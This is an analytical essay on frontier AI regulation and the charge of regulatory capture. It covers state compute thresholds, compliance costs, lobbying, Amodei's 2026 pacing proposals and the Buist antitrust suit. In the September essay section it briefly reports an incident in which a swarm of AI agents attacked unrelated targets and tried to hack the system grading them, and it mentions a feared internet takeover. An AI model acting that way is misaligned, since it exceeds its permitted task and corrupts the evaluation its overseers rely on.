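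The law is less clear about a startup that modifies somebody else's model. The computing power that counts towards New York's threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). Read alone, that could make a startup a frontier developer for lightly adjusting a very large open-weight model. But another definition requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that the startup isn't covered. Even if it were, its revenue would exempt it from the main duties, and the clause that sets fines mentions only large developers. The European Commission's guidance, which is more explicit, generally treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

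New York's first version had also covered smaller models distilled from larger ones, or trained on their output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The law firm summary published by Mondaq shows that only a company past the $100 million line counted as a large developer, so a small company that distilled a model would still have escaped the duties placed on large ones. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* nevertheless presents the provision as a reach into smaller models.

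Thresholds can also move. Legislators could lower the $500 million line by ordinary amendment, and from 2028 New York's regulator can use its annual report to recommend changes. The computing threshold becomes easier to reach even if it stays the same. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model takes 10²⁵ operations would pass 10²⁶ in less than two years.

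There is also a safety argument for lowering the computing threshold, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Anderljung and colleagues concede that if millions of people could afford to build dangerous models, it might be better to regulate how the models are used. An exemption that protects competition today could later exempt developers whose work matters for safety, and legislators would then have to choose between competition and safety.

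### What compliance costs

The published cost figures are mostly estimates. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. A fixed cost of €400,000 would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning €10 million. But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent figure to a 2021 study, which predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Neither figure measures what a company has paid, and both are of little use for estimating the cost of SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year.

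Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, has a longer record. *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that multiple studies associate the law with fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. These findings support Andreessen's mechanism. But the GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, so the findings are better evidence of what happens without a size threshold than of what SB 53 will do.

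Safety pressure might even help newcomers. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a market in which safety violations hurt a large company's reputation more than a small one's. The newcomer can therefore give up some safety for better performance and enter the market more easily. The drawback is what the paper calls a "race to the bottom for safety". The model concerns reputation, but a size exemption could work the same way, because it lets smaller developers compete by taking less care. The effect also depends on the safety objective, and according to the paper, some objectives would probably affect entry quite differently.

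### Who lobbied for what

Companies' positions on SB 1047 fit poorly with the claim that the "bootleggers" wanted these laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, as did a16z. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a newer challenger, supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, and Amodei argued that the young science of testing AI was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" (quoted in Yew and Judge, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, 2025). After the bill was amended, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

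Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. The California Legislature's official analysis, *SB 53*, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) of a16z complained that bills like those in California and New York required complex, costly procedures. They also argued on constitutional grounds that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the national market to Congress.

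By then Altman had given up on licensing. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". OpenAI was much larger than in 2023 and had more to gain from a barrier to newcomers, yet he argued against one. The Trump administration was hostile to such rules, so OpenAI may have stopped asking for what it couldn't get. Altman may also have come to see how much a licence would slow OpenAI itself. Either way, his 2023 testimony is poor evidence of what OpenAI was seeking two years later.

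By the end of 2025, Andreessen's firm, a16z, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, were funding the same campaign against safety regulation. Both were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules, and its first named target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

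Anthropic is the exception, and its support for SB 53 is consistent with both Andreessen's theory and sincere worry. But a theory that predicts support from large AI companies in general has to explain why most of them resisted the bills during these years.

### Capture by weak rules

Scholars of regulation use "capture" more broadly than Andreessen does, to include companies getting a rule weakened or stopped. Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), citing Metcalf, attributes this potential to rapid innovation, the companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources. These conditions would help a company seeking a barrier to entry as much as one seeking to avoid regulation.

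For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and asked which outcome worried them. A majority feared that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted this was happening. One said the worry that rules keep newcomers out "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured at that point.

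In 15 of the 17 interviews, participants identified agenda-setting as a method of influence. Agenda-setting includes steering officials towards some risks and away from others. Participants identified direct advocacy in 13 interviews and industry's influence on academic research in ten. The interviewer had shown them a list of methods, which may have shaped these counts. The study shows that informed outsiders had a different worry from Andreessen's, but the people most likely to share his were missing from the sample. The researchers contacted nobody working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI, and none of the listed participants was a startup founder or investor.

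Yew and Judge argue that companies can bring about weak rules by using safety practices, such as evaluations of their own models, to direct regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. The practices may still work, and Yew and Judge say they aren't claiming otherwise. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases fitting patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits. The articles came from moments when lobbying was most visible, so the count doesn't measure how common capture is in general or how often it succeeds.

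One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suggested how even a mild law could favour incumbents. A large company may want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors have to match them while it avoids new spending. This fits the laws of 2025 fairly well. According to the RAISE Act's findings, the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry practice. The law therefore requires little more of them, while a newcomer whose revenue passes $500 million may have to build a framework from scratch. This gives incumbents an advantage, though a company with that much revenue is hardly a startup.

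## The companies ask for binding rules and a coordinated slowdown, 2026

The state laws of 2025 mostly require large developers to publish their safety practices. In June 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a law that could block the release of a model. By September he also wanted permission for Anthropic to coordinate with its competitors on how fast to build, and critics began to use the word "cartel" in its ordinary sense.

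### A power to block releases

Amodei made the first proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Axios covered on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He said Anthropic had settled for transparency laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and an early law might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had changed this by showing how seriously frontier models threaten cybersecurity.

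Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model if it judged from the tests that the risks were unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

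Amodei's plan is close to licensing, though Altman's 2023 proposal would have stopped any developer without a licence. Amodei would require the test but allow the release unless the government found a reason to stop it, and developers would not need permission to train a model. In practice the difference may be small, because a government that can block any large model after a compulsory test largely decides which ones come out. Amodei compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, but those are stricter, because the agency has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers.

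He includes two protections against abuse. The power to block would cover only the four named risks, so an agency could not block a model because of its politics or its effect on jobs. The law would also need safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" by officials who might reward friends or punish enemies. Neither protection would stop the leading firms from getting their existing practices written into the rules. Private testing could instead lead to the weak regulation that most of Wei's interviewees feared, because lenient testers would attract more business if developers were free to choose and pay their own testers.

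The plan is also harder on open-weight models than on closed ones. Amodei wants the release of a dangerous model "blocked or reversed", but an open-weight release can't be reversed. A cautious regulator would therefore demand more evidence before an open release, which would favour companies that keep their models closed, as Anthropic does. Regulating deployment also doesn't fully answer Howard's objection from 2023 that a company can keep a restricted model to itself and use it to build the next one.

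By the middle of July, Altman and Demis Hassabis had published their own plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three men wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role. Altman had told the Senate 14 months earlier that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Andreessen's theory predicts that large AI companies will ask for regulation, so it fits the summer of 2026 better than the lobbying over SB 1047 and SB 53. But the companies' own explanation, that the models had become more dangerous, predicts the same change.

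### The September essay and the antitrust waiver

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet.

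His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

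Competition law makes a coordinated slowdown difficult because it restricts what competitors may agree with each other. Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver, which would let rivals hold certain conversations about safety that the law might otherwise forbid. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, governments would only have to allow the talks, not take part in them. An American waiver would not settle the matter in Europe, where the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

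Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Constantin dates Altman's reply to the day after the essay, but Constantin's own article is dated 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Elon Musk's full endorsement was "Dario is right".

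ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported on 15 September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Trump thought no regulation was needed. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called him a fool for saying so, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the year before, replied that the firms were free to slow down but should not "form a cartel". The same charge heads The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026): "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

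On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary AI accord with the companies. The other signatories included Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. None of these commitments limits how fast anyone builds AI, and Trump described the accord as "morally binding". But according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If that happens, newcomers will have to meet standards that today's largest companies agreed to first.

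### From protection to agreement

In September 2026, Sacks accused the firms of wanting to agree among themselves to compete less, whereas the cartel Andreessen described in 2023 needed no such agreement.

The two charges describe harm to different groups. A barrier to entry hurts newcomers, while a slowdown by the leaders gives newcomers time to catch up, unless it binds them too. An agreement to slow down most directly hurts customers, who get worse products than competition would have given them.

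The government's role also differs. Andreessen's cartel depends on state protection, and his scenario was probably legal, since American antitrust law generally lets companies lobby together even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The law treats an agreement to restrain competition differently, and the absence of government approval makes such an agreement riskier.

Critics could fairly quote one passage in Amodei's September essay, where he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, and coordination prevents that loss. This is a good reason to coordinate if the danger is real. It is also why firms join cartels, since a company that cuts its output alone mostly helps its competitors.

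### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers took the charge to court on 18 September with a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business that Musk had merged into SpaceX. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

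The plaintiffs are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege a horizontal agreement, one between direct competitors, to slow how fast the four companies improve their products. Section 1 does not cover companies that each decide separately to slow down, so the plaintiffs must show that there was an agreement.

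The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

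This evidence varies in strength. Musk's three words express an opinion and commit his company to nothing. Altman made a commitment about evaluators, but it concerns inspection rather than the pace of development. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between competitors, though competitors can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down.

The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The inference from the request seems weak, because a careful company would ask about the law before acting, and fewer companies will ask if asking counts against them. The inference from the decision is harder to dismiss, because Altman said openly that OpenAI would not wait.

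The complaint does not allege that the companies' fears are fake, which is probably wise, since sincerity may not help the defendants much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The AI companies could try to distinguish their case, but under this precedent a good motive is not enough.

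Much would then depend on how a court classified the agreement. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se". They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared safety standard has a much better chance under the rule of reason. No court had yet tested the allegations described in reports of the September filing.

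### Who should set the pace

Some lawyers had anticipated the antitrust problem. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. It also proposes legal safe harbours for responsible cooperation. Another Lawfare article argues that real or perceived uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. It quotes a leading AI company's statement that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

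Antimonopoly writers distrust the request for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without it. An exemption for talks about testing methods or security would be easier to defend than one for limits on training, because companies can share a test and still compete on everything else. But Amodei's second step also includes limits on the rate of progress, which restrict competition directly.

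The libertarian magazine Reason made a simpler suggestion in the title of *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026). Slowing down alone is plainly legal, but a company that does so gives up its lead to others who may be less careful. The danger might then remain while the careful company loses influence over it. This is a weaker excuse for refusing a short delay. Anthropic later postponed the start of training for its next model by six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

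Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, objected to the idea that the industry could regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a shorter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because bank supervisors are backed by the government's power to impose serious penalties and the evaluators are not.

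Anthropic's evaluators have the right to publish their findings, which could embarrass the company or inform a later law. Karpf's point still applies to any company willing to be embarrassed. It also shows the companies' dilemma. If they coordinate without a law, they face the charge of being a cartel. A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would make an agreement between them unnecessary, but the critics who fear regulatory capture would object to the law. Sacks made both objections within three months.

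A private agreement might not last. Each company does best if the others slow down while it carries on, and a company about to sell shares has an added reason to show investors rapid progress. Cartels often fail because members cheat in secret. Embedded evaluators would make cheating easier to detect, which a safety agreement needs but which would also help a cartel. Neither a safety agreement nor a cartel could do much about a competitor that never joined.

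### Kokotajlo's test

Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, proposed testing the charge of regulatory capture by looking at the leading companies' progress a year later. He reasoned that a firm trying to protect its position would not want to slow down, because that would give its rivals a chance to catch up. If the leaders have slowed and lost ground by then, the talk of pacing was not a scheme to entrench them. If they are still racing ahead while the rules hold others back, the critics were right.

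The test is attractive because it relies on what companies do, so nobody has to guess what Amodei or Altman privately believes. It also requires companies to give something up, whereas they lose little by issuing a false warning until somebody has to act on it.

The result could still be hard to interpret. If a law slows everyone, or if the rivals join the agreement, the gap between companies may stay the same even if the slowdown is real. Amodei also wants the United States to maintain export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese developers might fail to catch up for reasons unrelated to pacing. He predicts that progress "will still seem fast" after a slowdown, so an observer who sees rapid progress in late 2027 will need to estimate how much faster it would otherwise have been.

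The test also can't clear the companies of both charges. A real slowdown that erased the leaders' advantage would be strong evidence against regulatory capture. But the plaintiffs in *Buist* say the companies illegally agreed to a real slowdown.

### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the companies asked for limits again. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, with companies required to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI.

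Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a general pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But according to VandeHei and Allen, he suggested that developers be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have authority to block training as well as releases.

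The waiting period fills the gap in his June plan, because it applies to what a company does with a model internally. It would also limit how fast companies could use each model to build a better one. Even if building each model took no time, a developer could complete only about six steps a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. The wait would slow the leading companies more than most, since they have the best models to build with. The power to block training, by contrast, could protect them, because a regulator could use it to stop a newcomer before it had anything to sell. That power also makes the plan a good deal closer to licensing than the June plan was.

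Amodei also reported that Anthropic had acted on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that the company had put off pre-training its next model, the long first stage of learning from large amounts of data, until at least January. Six weeks is a small part of the year that Kokotajlo's test requires, but Anthropic accepted the delay without a waiver or a law.

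Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. This was a return to Andreessen's original complaint. The argument about fixed costs is sound, for the reasons that applied to the state laws, but the one about small models depends on the computing threshold. If Amodei's new plan kept the threshold from June, most small custom models would fall below it, although a business that adapts a very large model might need the kind of clarification that New York's law lacks.

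According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates answer that smaller models carry risks too, especially when people can download and customise them, leaving few safeguards in place. A law covering those models would address more of the danger, but it would also impose on small developers the costs that Sacks describes.
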